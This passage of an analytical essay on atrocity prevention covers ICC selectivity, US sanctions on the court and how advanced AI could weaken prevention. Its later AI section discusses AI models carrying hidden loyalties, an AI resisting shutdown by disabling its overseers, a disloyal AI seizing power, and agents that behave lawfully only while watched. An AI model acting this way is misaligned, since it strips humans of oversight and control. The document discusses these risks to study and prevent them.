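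Eleven of the 65 suspects were Russians, Israelis or South Ossetian officials. None of the eleven had appeared in The Hague by then, while about half of the other 54 had. Timing explains part of the gap, because the judges issued all eleven warrants after 2021. Holding office also protects people who have no patron. Al-Bashir stayed in power for ten years after his first warrant, and Kenyatta and Ruto came to The Hague while in office and their cases collapsed. A great power adds to this protection by improving a suspect's chance of staying in office and giving other states a reason not to arrest a suspect who travels.

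African governments have a different complaint about the same record. *Five countries announce departure from International Criminal Court* (Walker, 2026) reports that when Chad announced its withdrawal in July 2026, it objected that nine of the court's 13 investigations and the cases of six of its seven detainees concerned Africa. The ICC itself lists 18 investigations, ten of them in Africa. Most of the early African cases began at the request of the government concerned, according to The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. Governments that request an investigation usually want their enemies tried, which helps explain why so many of the suspects are rebels.

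Military intervention has been selective too. NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs in 1995, Yugoslavia in 1999 and Libya in 2011. None of the three had nuclear weapons or an ally willing to fight on its side. Russian forces killed tens of thousands of civilians in Chechnya from 1994 onwards, and no government proposed bombing Russia. The Security Council has imposed sanctions over attacks on civilians in Darfur and Libya, but a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

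### Clients of the Cold War powers

Great powers protected governments more openly during the Cold War. While the Indonesian army was killing suspected communists in 1965, the US embassy gave it lists with several thousand names, and Washington secretly sent money to a civilian movement helping to hunt them down. Britain spread propaganda against the Indonesian Communist Party, the largest communist party outside the Soviet Union and China. Western governments then gave Suharto aid and loans. The army had its own weapons and motives and would probably have carried out the massacres without foreign help. But the support meant that Suharto faced no penalty abroad for the killing.

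In 1971 Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, was carrying messages between Richard Nixon and the Chinese leadership. In April the American consul in Dhaka, Archer Blood, and many of his colleagues sent Washington a telegram protesting its silence about the massacres in East Pakistan. Nixon had Blood recalled, let some arms shipments continue and refused to put public pressure on Yahya. When India's army entered the war in December, the United States supported ceasefire resolutions and the Soviet Union vetoed them to help India. The vetoes gave India time to defeat the Pakistani army, and the defeat ended the killing.

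After Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, China rearmed them along the Thai border. Vietnam was a Soviet ally, and the United States and most of Vietnam's neighbours did not want to reward its invasion. In September 1979 the UN General Assembly voted by 71 to 35 to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. They held it alone until 1982, and then as part of a coalition until the peace agreement of 1991. Governments that voted this way could say they were defending the rule against changing a government by invasion, but leaving the seat empty would also have defended it. A UN-backed court convicted three Khmer Rouge leaders, the first in 2010, twelve years after Pol Pot died.

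Guatemala's army destroyed hundreds of Maya villages in the early 1980s. On 4 December 1982 Ronald Reagan met its military ruler, Efraín Ríos Montt, and told reporters that Ríos Montt was getting "a bum rap" over human rights. Within days Guatemalan soldiers murdered more than 200 people in the village of Dos Erres. The next month Reagan lifted an embargo on military spare parts. Congress still restricted aid and Guatemala bought many of its weapons from Israel, so American support was more political than military. A Guatemalan court convicted Ríos Montt of genocide in 2013, but the country's highest court annulled the verdict ten days later, and he died during a retrial.

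The Soviet Union protected its clients in the same way. It supplied huge quantities of weapons to Ethiopia's Mengistu Haile Mariam while his government murdered tens of thousands of opponents. Mengistu lost power in 1991, as Soviet support ended, and fled to Zimbabwe.

Events in Indonesia later showed that a patron can influence a government by withdrawing support. On 9 September 1999, while the Indonesian army and its militias were burning East Timor, Bill Clinton suspended American military ties with Indonesia. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank put their loans in doubt. Three days later Indonesia agreed to admit an Australian-led force. Indonesia had faced almost no such pressure in 1975, though it might have had less effect then, because in 1999 the country was recovering from a financial crisis and unusually dependent on foreign lenders.

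### Vetoes, exemptions and agreements

Russia's vetoes over Syria are the best-known example since the Cold War of a great power protecting another government. They mattered so much because Syria had never joined the International Criminal Court, so the court needed a referral from the UN Security Council. The Council has made only two referrals, for Darfur and Libya.

China has a veto on the UN Security Council, has not joined the Rome Statute, and trades with almost every country. At the end of August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. On 6 October the UN Human Rights Council, where no country has a veto, voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on the report. Nobody had proposed an investigation or a penalty. Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and the United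 Arab Emirates were among the mainly Muslim countries that voted against the debate.

The United States obtained exemptions in the Security Council's referrals to the International Criminal Court (ICC). In 2005 the Council referred Darfur to the ICC but gave soldiers and officials from other non-member states immunity for anything they did there on an authorised mission, unless their own government waived it. The United States had made this a condition for not vetoing the referral. The 2011 referral of Libya contained a similar exemption, which covered American pilots. In 2002 and 2003 the Council also suspended possible ICC cases against peacekeepers from non-member states. It did not renew the measure in 2004, after photographs emerged of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

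From 2002 the United States also persuaded governments to promise never to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court (ICC). More than a hundred signed, and nobody has ever invoked one of the agreements, according to the Zoryan Institute. Congress had authorised cuts in military aid to ICC members that refused to sign, and American generals complained about the consequences. The agreements may have made arrests less likely, but the ICC has never publicly charged an American, so the agreements remain untested.

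### The warrants for Putin and Netanyahu

On 17 March 2023 ICC judges issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, the court's first for the leader of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. On 21 November 2024 they issued warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Netanyahu was the first leader of a close American ally whom the court had accused. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that he and Gallant were responsible for using starvation as a method of war in Gaza, and for murder and persecution. Both men deny the accusations.

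Every ICC member state has a duty to arrest the three men. Mongolia received Putin with an honour guard in September 2024. Tajikistan has failed to arrest him twice, and gave notice of its withdrawal from the court on 20 November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch. Hungary welcomed Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced its withdrawal the same day. France suggested that he had immunity because Israel is not a member, and Germany's chancellor said he would find a way for Netanyahu to visit. ICC judges ruled that Mongolia and Hungary had broken their obligations, but they could only report the breaches to the other members.

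The warrants have limited both leaders' travel. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in August 2023 and another in Brazil in November 2024. In September 2025 Netanyahu's aircraft took a longer route to New York that avoided the airspace of several European members. There is much less evidence that the warrants changed how either man fought. Israel stopped all food and other supplies from entering Gaza for eleven weeks from March 2025, although Netanyahu already faced a charge of starving civilians there. Ukraine has identified more than 19,000 children taken to Russia or Russian-held territory. By the end of 2025 it had recovered fewer than 2,000, many of them with the help of mediators such as Qatar.

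### The American and Israeli objections

In a letter to the ICC's president on 29 June 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) argued that the court has no power over Americans anywhere because a treaty "cannot bind a non-consenting country". That principle is sound, and no lawyer on the other side disputes it. Rubio, the US secretary of state, added in July that Americans govern themselves partly through their own courts, and that unelected officials abroad would take away that part of their self-government (Jewish Insider's *Marco Rubio launches sweeping diplomatic offensive against ICC* (2026)).

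The court's defenders usually reply that it tries people for crimes committed on the territory of a state that did consent to its jurisdiction. An American who commits murder in France can stand trial there even if the United States objects, and France may hand such a case to an international court. Stanford Law School's *What does the Trump Administration Statement on Dismantling the ICC Really Mean?* calls this a protection of the territorial state's own sovereignty. The United States can also keep Americans from being tried at the court by genuinely investigating them at home, as Just Security notes.

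The argument about immunity is harder to answer than the related one about consent. A serving president is normally immune from the courts of other countries, so France could not try one even for a murder in Paris. ICC members gave up that immunity for their own leaders when they accepted the Rome Statute, but Russia, Israel and the United States are not members. In 2019, in a dispute over Jordan's failure to arrest al-Bashir, ICC appeal judges held that heads of state have no immunity before international courts under customary law. Many international lawyers think the ruling went too far. If they are right, the warrants for Putin and Netanyahu are open to challenge while the two men remain in office, but those for Gallant and lower-ranking suspects are harder to challenge.

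Israel argues that Palestine is not a state, and that under the Oslo accords of the 1990s the Palestinians have no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis and so could not pass any on to the ICC. It also says that its own courts can deal with crimes by its forces. In 2021 ICC judges decided by two votes to one that Palestine counts as a state for the purposes of the Rome Statute, which it joined in 2015, and that the Oslo accords did not limit the court's jurisdiction at that stage. In April 2025 appeal judges told a lower chamber to examine Israel's challenge properly, so the question of jurisdiction was still open after the court issued the warrants. A working national court system blocks an ICC case only if the country's authorities are dealing with the same conduct. Israel's courts are independent enough to have put Netanyahu on trial for corruption, but Israel had opened no criminal investigation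 of him over aid to Gaza when the ICC judges issued the warrant.

The American position would be stronger if Washington had applied it to Russia. Russia is not a member either, yet in March 2022 the Senate encouraged ICC members to seek an investigation of Russian forces in Ukraine, and in 2023 the Biden administration gave the court evidence, as The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) notes. Just Security reports that Donald Trump told his cabinet in July 2026 that the campaign against the court was about "trying to defend Bibi and various other people". The inconsistency does not refute the legal argument. Unease about the court's reach also goes beyond Trump's party. In January 2025, 45 House Democrats voted with the Republicans for sanctions, and another contributor to Just Security sees the vote as a warning that the court's defenders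 should not ignore. In *The ICC Has Real Flaws*, Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the State Department under George W. Bush, accepts much of the criticism but says that both parties long thought an imperfect court was better than none.

### Sanctions on the court and withdrawals from it

Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025 and immediately applied them to the ICC prosecutor, Karim Khan, whom the member states removed in July 2026 for serious misconduct. Some later sanctions were a direct response to rulings. In December 2025, Rubio named two judges in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* (Rubio, 2025), citing their votes against an Israeli appeal three days earlier. He added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, in August 2026. People on the list lose their credit cards and bank accounts and cannot book a hotel room online, even in countries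 that oppose the sanctions.

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the entire International Criminal Court on its sanctions list. Americans may no longer pay the court or supply it with goods and services, but temporary licences allow most existing business to continue. The broadest licence expires on 7 April 2027, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. Foreign banks may also stop serving the court because they need access to the American financial system. In his announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* reprinted, Rubio said that allies who rely on American troops should "rein in the court".

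The ICC has prepared for sanctions by replacing Microsoft software and paying part of its staff's salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. Japan paid its yearly contribution early. But a partner organisation has already pulled out of a project providing medical care to victims, delaying it by more than a year.

Washington cannot abolish the court because only its members can dissolve it, according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026). It has therefore urged them to leave. Chad's foreign minister said that an American official asked his government on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and four days later Chad announced that it would leave. Anderson's *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* (2026) reports that on 22 September Trump called on every member to withdraw.

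Several of the seven countries now leaving the court had their own reasons. Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali first announced their departure in 2025 and accused the court of selective justice. Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) points out that their notices did not mention the mass killings of civilians by their own armies. Venezuela was under investigation. Leaving will not protect any of them from cases over earlier crimes, as Duterte's case shows. A country can also reverse its decision to leave, as Hungary did when its parliament voted to stay after a change of government.

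On 19 November Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin declared after a summit in Shenzhen that the ICC and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction", and that the immunity of officials was of paramount importance (NDTV's *Xi Jinping, Trump, Putin Meet In Historic Summit, Discuss 'What Is Democracy'*). Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin*. The declaration changed no law, but in it three governments that usually protect rival clients took the same side against the court.

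The members' annual meeting began on 30 November and was due to end on 7 December. They had moved it from New York to The Hague because American sanctions and visa rules would have kept some participants away. Diplomats there were discussing who should negotiate with Washington. One idea was to exempt troops on international missions, and another was to stop the court from prosecuting sitting heads of state, which would halt the case against Putin while he is in office. An amendment would need a two-thirds vote of the members and then ratification. Infokava cites an estimate that no vote could come before December 2027. Van den Berg reports that members were unlikely to agree to blanket immunity for nationals of non-member states.

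### Whether restraining only the weak saves lives

One view of this record is that impunity at the top empties the whole regime. If the worst offenders are exempt, the rule looks like a tool of the strong, and weaker governments stop respecting it. On the opposing view, a court that restrains only militias and friendless presidents still saves the people those men would have killed. The disagreement is partly about arithmetic:

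fall in total killing = share done by actors the regime can reach × reduction among those actors

If protected governments do 70% of the killing and courts and peacekeepers cut everyone else's by 20%, total killing falls by 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. Impunity would cancel that gain only if it made the protected governments kill about 9% more than they would without the courts and peacekeepers. That is hard to believe, because Suharto, Yahya and Ríos Montt had impunity long before the ICC existed, and abolishing the court would not take impunity away from their successors.

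The protected share can grow, however, because leaders can look for a protector. The juntas in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger broke with their Western partners and moved closer to Russia. If enough leaders do the same and the protected share rises from 70% to 80%, the gain falls from 6% to 4%. This is a better argument for the pessimists than the claim that unfairness destroys respect for the rule, since most governments that complain of unfairness have something to hide.

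Nobody knows what share of killers have a great power behind them. Non-state groups committed more than nine-tenths of the one-sided violence that Uppsala's researchers recorded in 2025, which suggests that most do not. But Sudan accuses the United Arab Emirates, a wealthy state, of supplying the largest of those groups, the Rapid Support Forces. The figures also leave out the bombardment of Gaza and of Ukrainian cities.

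The optimists add that powerful governments would not fight so hard against a court that had no force. Rubio called the Netanyahu warrant "a trial run" for going after American leaders (Dawn), and he seems to mean it. But sanctions are easy for Washington to impose and popular with many of Trump's voters, so they are weak evidence that it fears the court. Fear of arrest can also lead an army to hide its soldiers' identities without restraining their conduct. In January 2025, after a reservist on holiday in Brazil fled a war crimes complaint, the Israeli army began hiding the names and faces of soldiers who gave interviews, which protected them but did nothing to protect people in Gaza.

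The sanctions could still prove the pessimists right, and more directly than by setting a bad example. All of the court's cases depend on the same budget, banks and suppliers. If these fail after 7 April 2027, the investigation of El Fasher will stop along with the case against Netanyahu, and militia leaders with no powerful allies will benefit from a measure meant to protect Americans and Israelis. The UN Secretary-General's spokesman raised this danger on the day of the announcement, especially for the cases that the Security Council itself had referred (Shafaq News' *Widespread condemnation of US sanctions against the ICC* (2026)).

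## How advanced AI could remove what prevention depends on

No government has yet committed a mass atrocity with AI systems doing most of the work of its soldiers, police and officials. Whether the prevention regimes could restrain one that did is therefore a theoretical question, but the record since 1945 shows what prevention has depended on. Most leaders who stood trial in The Hague had lost power first. Yahya Jammeh left The Gambia partly because his soldiers would not fight for him. Indonesia admitted foreign troops to East Timor after its lenders signalled that they might withhold funds. Witnesses and satellite images helped to prove the case against Myanmar, and stronger armies ended the killing in Cambodia, Bangladesh and Rwanda. The courts also needed human commanders to put on trial. Advanced AI could weaken all of these conditions, some much more than others.

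### Rulers who need fewer people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a few leaders seize power without the many people whose cooperation this has always required. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can leak the plan, but leaders could act without them if AI systems could do their jobs. A head of government might insist that the army's AI systems obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company might give its models a hidden loyalty, which the models could pass on when they help build their successors. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

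A simple formula shows why numbers matter:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − chance that each person talks)^number of people

If a plot needs 300 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If it needs only ten people, the chance falls to about 10%. Replacing the other 290 with copies of one AI model would not restore the lost protection, because copies with the same training would probably all cooperate or all refuse.

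History suggests that subordinates do less to restrain massacres than coups. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men, before they shot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, that those who did not feel up to it could step out. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of some 500 did so at first. Scott Straus estimates that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide. Its organisers found them within about three months, so the need for many killers did not protect the Tutsi. Advanced AI would make a larger difference to who could attempt such a crime, since a faction too small or too hated to recruit an army might no longer need one.

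A ruler could do without human soldiers only if machines could guard buildings, search houses and make arrests, in addition to writing and hacking. Until then, he still needs soldiers, although AI surveillance could help him find the disloyal ones before they act.

A ruler whom nobody can remove has almost nothing to fear from a court. The hypothetical president in the deterrence inequality had a 20% chance of losing power, and his expected sentence was about eleven months. If loyal machines cut that chance to 1%, his expected sentence would fall to 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 25 years, or about 16 days. Even a perfect court, one that caught and convicted every fallen leader, would raise it only to three months, which is still less than the eleven months he faces now from a court that catches few people.

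Advanced AI could also make a massacre much less useful to a ruler. If AI systems already secured his hold on office, he would have less reason for the kind of killing that governments commit to win a war or stay in power. He would be as dangerous as ever if he wanted to destroy a group as an end in itself, as the Nazi leaders did. The worst period could come before his control is complete, while people are still resisting.

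Governments could also stop needing people without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation. As AI replaces human labour, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. In the paper's milder scenario, people still live well from investments or state payments but lose influence over what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people struggle to meet basic needs in a country that looks rich. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies would lose little money by abandoning or killing part of its population.

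This argument holds only if AI replaces nearly all human work, because a government that still depends on a tenth of its people has a reason to look after at least that tenth. It also assumes that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in all such gradual scenarios. Oil states offer a partial test. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, while oil money has helped the ruling family of Equatorial Guinea rule without its citizens' consent. If AI revenue works the same way, its effects will depend heavily on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

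### Foreign suppliers and foreign armies

Sanctions and aid cuts work on governments that need something from abroad. A government would have less to fear from these measures if its country's own AI systems and robots produced most of what the country used. But the country would also need its own energy, minerals and computer chips, and almost no country could supply all of these itself today. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. For now, then, using AI makes most countries more dependent on foreign suppliers, and other governments could exploit that.

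Suppliers also have some of this power. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit had apparently moved the data by then. A chip embargo has a similar weakness, because chips a government already owns keep working for years. An embargo would also do little to the United States or China, which have their own AI suppliers.

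A government with far better AI than anyone else's might become too strong for foreign armies to remove, even if it had no nuclear weapons. Its lead would have to be large and last long enough for factories to turn designs into weapons. Rivals only a few months behind could probably catch up before then. This is why Davidson and his co-authors want several parties to have access to the most capable systems, so that no single group can use them unopposed. However, wider access also gives militias and terrorists better tools.

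### Witnesses and the responsibility gap

Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, confessed in 1996 to shooting prisoners after the fall of Srebrenica and later testified about his superiors. If machines do the shooting, there may be no such witness. Survivors may have their own recordings, but the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in 2019 of a "liar's dividend", in which a guilty government can dismiss genuine footage as fake because people know that software can fabricate video.

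Lawyers and philosophers have debated for two decades whom to punish when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be no one who can fairly be punished, because the programmer could not foresee what a learning machine would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion in 2015 and called for a ban on such weapons.

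The Rome Statute could allow such a gap. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, and it normally has to prove intent and knowledge. A commander is also liable for crimes that he should have known his forces were committing. But a drone has no criminal intent, so if it attacks a column of refugees on its own, there may be no crime for which the commander is liable. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that the state should pay for such serious harm even if no individual is guilty. Compensation would help survivors, but it would not deter a general who pays none of it himself.

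For mass atrocities, the gap is narrower than this debate suggests. Such atrocities are deliberate by definition, and a president who orders drones to exterminate a minority is as guilty as one who orders soldiers to do it. The harder case is a leader who tells an AI system to secure a province by any means. Radovan Karadžić similarly left his intent unstated in written orders to clear villages lawfully. The orders worked because his subordinates understood what he really wanted, and an AI system might learn to infer a leader's intent just as well.

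### A state, a small group and an AI system acting for itself

The existing tools were built for governments and armed groups with human members. They fit some AI-equipped perpetrators much better than others.

| Perpetrator | Fear of punishment | Public condemnation | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state using AI | Works only while its leaders could lose power | Works while they need voters, donors or allies | Possible if outside forces are stronger |
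| A small group seizing power with AI | Strongest before the attempt, from national police and courts | May persuade engineers or officers not to help | Possible if other states, or rivals at home, have comparable AI |
| An AI system acting for itself | No court could try it, and a threat to shut it down might backfire | No reason to expect any effect | Limits on its access, and defences it does not control |

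When a small group is plotting an atrocity, the best chance to stop it comes before anyone has been killed, while the plotters still work for a company or a ministry. Treason laws, audits of AI models and colleagues who report what they see can help at that stage, but international courts have no role. Prevention would therefore depend on the institutions of the one or two countries where the most capable systems are.

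Condemnation loses much of its force if a government needs neither soldiers nor voters. AI could also weaken its effect on the people a government still needs. Kulveit and his colleagues note that harmful ideologies used to be limited because communities that adopted them tended to lose out to others. They fear that AI systems will develop and spread absolutist political ideas faster than societies can learn to resist them. Exclusionary ideology is one of Harff's preconditions for genocide, so faster propaganda could raise the risk even in countries where soldiers and officials are still human.

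An AI system pursuing goals of its own is the hardest case for prevention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said in November 2026 that AI systems were showing their potential to act beyond the control of the people who build, test or use them, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026). A system with its own goals might have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it could not then achieve them. The threat of shutdown might therefore deter it, but would also give it a reason to disable the people able to shut it down, much as the threat of prison gives a dictator a reason to keep fighting.

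The last two cases in the table could merge. One contributor to a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that a human coup of this kind would make it very easy for a disloyal AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check.

In the harsher scenario of gradual disempowerment, many people could die without a perpetrator. The Genocide Convention forbids conditions of life "calculated" to destroy a group, which would not cover markets that slowly price people out of food and energy without anyone intending it. Courts and peacekeepers could not prevent these deaths, so taxes, property rights and welfare payments would matter more.

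### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

AI agents could also refuse to take part in atrocities more reliably than the policemen at Józefów did. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. They fear a government staffed by "AI henchmen", agents that carry out illegal orders more readily than human officials would. They propose that agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve their superiors only within the law and refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

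O'Keefe and colleagues think AI systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, so it is no longer necessary to translate a few rules into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined. An agent could look up the relevant statute, notice when it changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to place duties on the agents themselves. Suing the owners afterwards is a weak safeguard in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that before giving an agent any official power, governments should verify that it obeys the law even when someone tells it not to.

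If this worked, the similarity of copies would become an advantage, because a model that reliably refused to help with a massacre would refuse in every ministry and drone at once. But that similarity also means one successful act of tampering could remove every refusal.

Atrocities often comply with local law. Nazi Germany stripped Jews of citizenship by statute in 1935, and an AI agent that followed German law would have helped to enforce that statute. Designers would therefore have to make agents follow international law as well. The Rome Statute offers a usable rule, since it treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. But an agent that sees only its own task may still not recognise the crime, for example if it is asked for a train timetable and not told that the trains will be used for deportations.

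Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that the law already has models for an actor with duties but no full legal personality, and is more worried about the engineering, because an agent might behave lawfully during evaluation and stop when supervision weakens. In August 2025 more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields met to work on such questions. They did not aim for consensus (Institute for Law & AI, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026), and the proposal is still at the research stage.

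The weakest point of relying on law-following AI agents is adoption. A government that plans to kill civilians will not choose agents that refuse to help, so adoption would have the same selection effect as membership of the International Criminal Court. The agents would still help in two situations. A government might install them before a worse leader takes over, and that leader might find them hard to replace. Or a government might have to buy its AI from abroad, with the refusals built in. A government that controls its own models, or can retrain a freely available one, would face neither constraint.

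### Better detection and better proof

AI can also help investigators. The Syrian Archive, which collects footage of the war in Syria, worked with the VFRAME project to train software to find a particular cluster munition in a collection of videos too large for people to watch. Similar tools could translate intercepted messages, match faces across recordings or compare satellite images of thousands of villages every day. They could also help verify agreements by looking for hidden drone factories or for secret loyalties in an AI model.

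AI could even help prove genocidal intent, which judges have found hard to establish. Somebody would have to tell an AI agent whom to target, and an agent that keeps a full record of its instructions would preserve in explicit form what Karadžić only implied. But this depends on who holds the record. Myanmar did not preserve evidence even when the International Court of Justice ordered it to, and a government planning a massacre would probably switch off the logging. Copies held by a foreign supplier or an independent regulator would be much harder to destroy.

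More information would not by itself save many lives, because lack of information has seldom been the main obstacle. UN officials had Dallaire's warning about Rwanda three months before the genocide, and diplomats had years of warnings about the Rohingya. While the Rapid Support Forces were killing people in El Fasher, analysts at Yale University published satellite images that appeared to show bodies and bloodstained ground, but nobody sent troops. Faster detection is most useful when somebody is already prepared to act, such as a peacekeeping commander deciding which road to patrol.

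### The autonomous weapons talks after November 2026

Each of the main prevention regimes followed a catastrophe. Governments still have some chance of regulating autonomous weapons before one occurs. They regulated blinding lasers this early in 1995, when a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. But armies gave up little by renouncing these lasers, and they expect autonomous drones to be much more useful.

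The 128 members of that convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, not led by any major military power, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member could have blocked a decision. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

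The members agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. A group of government experts will write it and recommend its legal status, and it could become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had supported negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

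A binding ban on machines that target people would preserve two of the conditions prevention depends on, because a ruler would still need human subordinates and a court would still have someone to try. Supporters could seek a ban outside the convention, as governments did with the 1997 treaty against landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five European states that border Russia decided to leave it. A ban without the main producers would mostly bind countries that buy weapons from them, though these include many governments with a history of killing civilians.

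The convention also covers only armed conflict. Even a binding protocol would not stop a government from using autonomous weapons against its own people in peacetime, and it would never apply to the AI agents in the government's ministries and police stations.

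## What the record implies for estimates of future suffering

Researchers who study suffering risk, the risk of future suffering on a far larger scale than any so far, use past atrocities as part of their evidence. If societies have learned to prevent atrocities, that history may overstate the danger. On plausible assumptions, prevention regimes change the estimated risk only modestly, and whether they raise or lower it depends on which years the estimate is based on.

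### From past atrocities to suffering risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Such an event could occur even in a mostly happy future. In their example, a future with 10^35 happy beings also contains 10^25 unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy beings.

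The argument from history has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past atrocities show what people with great power do.
2. People, and perhaps AI systems, will have much more power in future.
3. There is therefore a substantial risk of suffering far greater than any in the past.

The main evidence for the first premise is the careers of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that all three were unusually manipulative, narcissistic, callous and sadistic, and that similar people could again gain extreme power. They concede that political instability or extremist ideology might explain the death tolls better. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Some autocrats, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, used their power comparatively well. The first premise is therefore true only of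 some powerful people, so an estimate of the risk needs to include how often powerful people do great harm.

The second premise is about scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that suffering risks mostly involve familiar causes, such as deliberate cruelty and indifference, which new technology and much larger populations could magnify. Those populations might include artificial minds. But more power doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) reports the common reply that better technology will make it easier for people to get what they want without making anyone suffer, and that few people want to cause harm for its own sake.

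The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that powerful people will keep committing atrocities about as often as they did before. The objection from learning is that rulers now face laws, courts and peacekeeping mandates that earlier rulers did not, so the past rate may overstate the future one.

### What the suffering-risk literature says about institutions

Althaus and Gloor do not discuss institutions for preventing atrocities. Later writers discuss institutions, but mostly domestic ones. Althaus and Baumann think people have probably already found many of the promising political safeguards against malevolent leaders, including checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy itself. In an essay on reforming democracy, Baumann (2020) adds that existing democratic systems may be quite good by historical standards. He notes that past totalitarian regimes were temporary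 and local, but fears that a stable global dictatorship may become possible. His book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) includes a chapter called "Better Politics" among its ways to reduce suffering risks.

Baumann comes closest to the objection from learning in *How can we reduce s-risks?* (2021). He observes that societies discourage deliberate harm by enforcing laws, such as bans on extortion, and that this "appears to be fairly successful". But he thinks the rule of law might break down in the extreme scenarios that may matter most. He recommends legal research on how to make such laws apply to nations, multinational companies and new kinds of actors.

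A ban on extortion works largely because the police are stronger than the extortionist, whereas an international court may face a government with an army. The success of domestic law is therefore weak evidence that similar rules would restrain a powerful state. Baumann and those who raise the objection from learning agree that institutions can restrain people, but they disagree about how much of that restraint would remain in the worst cases.

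### Which years the base rate comes from

A forecaster estimating future atrocities from past ones starts with a base rate, which is how often they have happened before. The right adjustment for institutional learning depends on whether the institutions already existed in the years used to calculate that rate.

Suppose, with illustrative inputs, that the prevention regimes cut atrocities by 30% among the actors they reach, and that they reach half of the actors who might commit one. Suppose also that only a fifth of this effect carries over to a future with advanced AI, which could remove much of what prevention depends on. Then

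present effect = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

future effect = 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

For every 100 atrocities that would have occurred in some period without the institutions, 85 occurred with them, and 97 would occur in a similar future period. A forecaster using data from before the institutions existed should therefore lower the count by 3%. A forecaster using data from the institutions' own period should raise it by about 14% (0.97 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.14), because those data already include the benefit of the institutions, and most of that benefit will disappear.

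The objection from learning can therefore lead to double counting. If the second forecaster deducts another 15% from the 85 because societies have learned, the result is 72, which is about 15% too low.

Nobody has measured any of the three inputs, so it is worth varying them.

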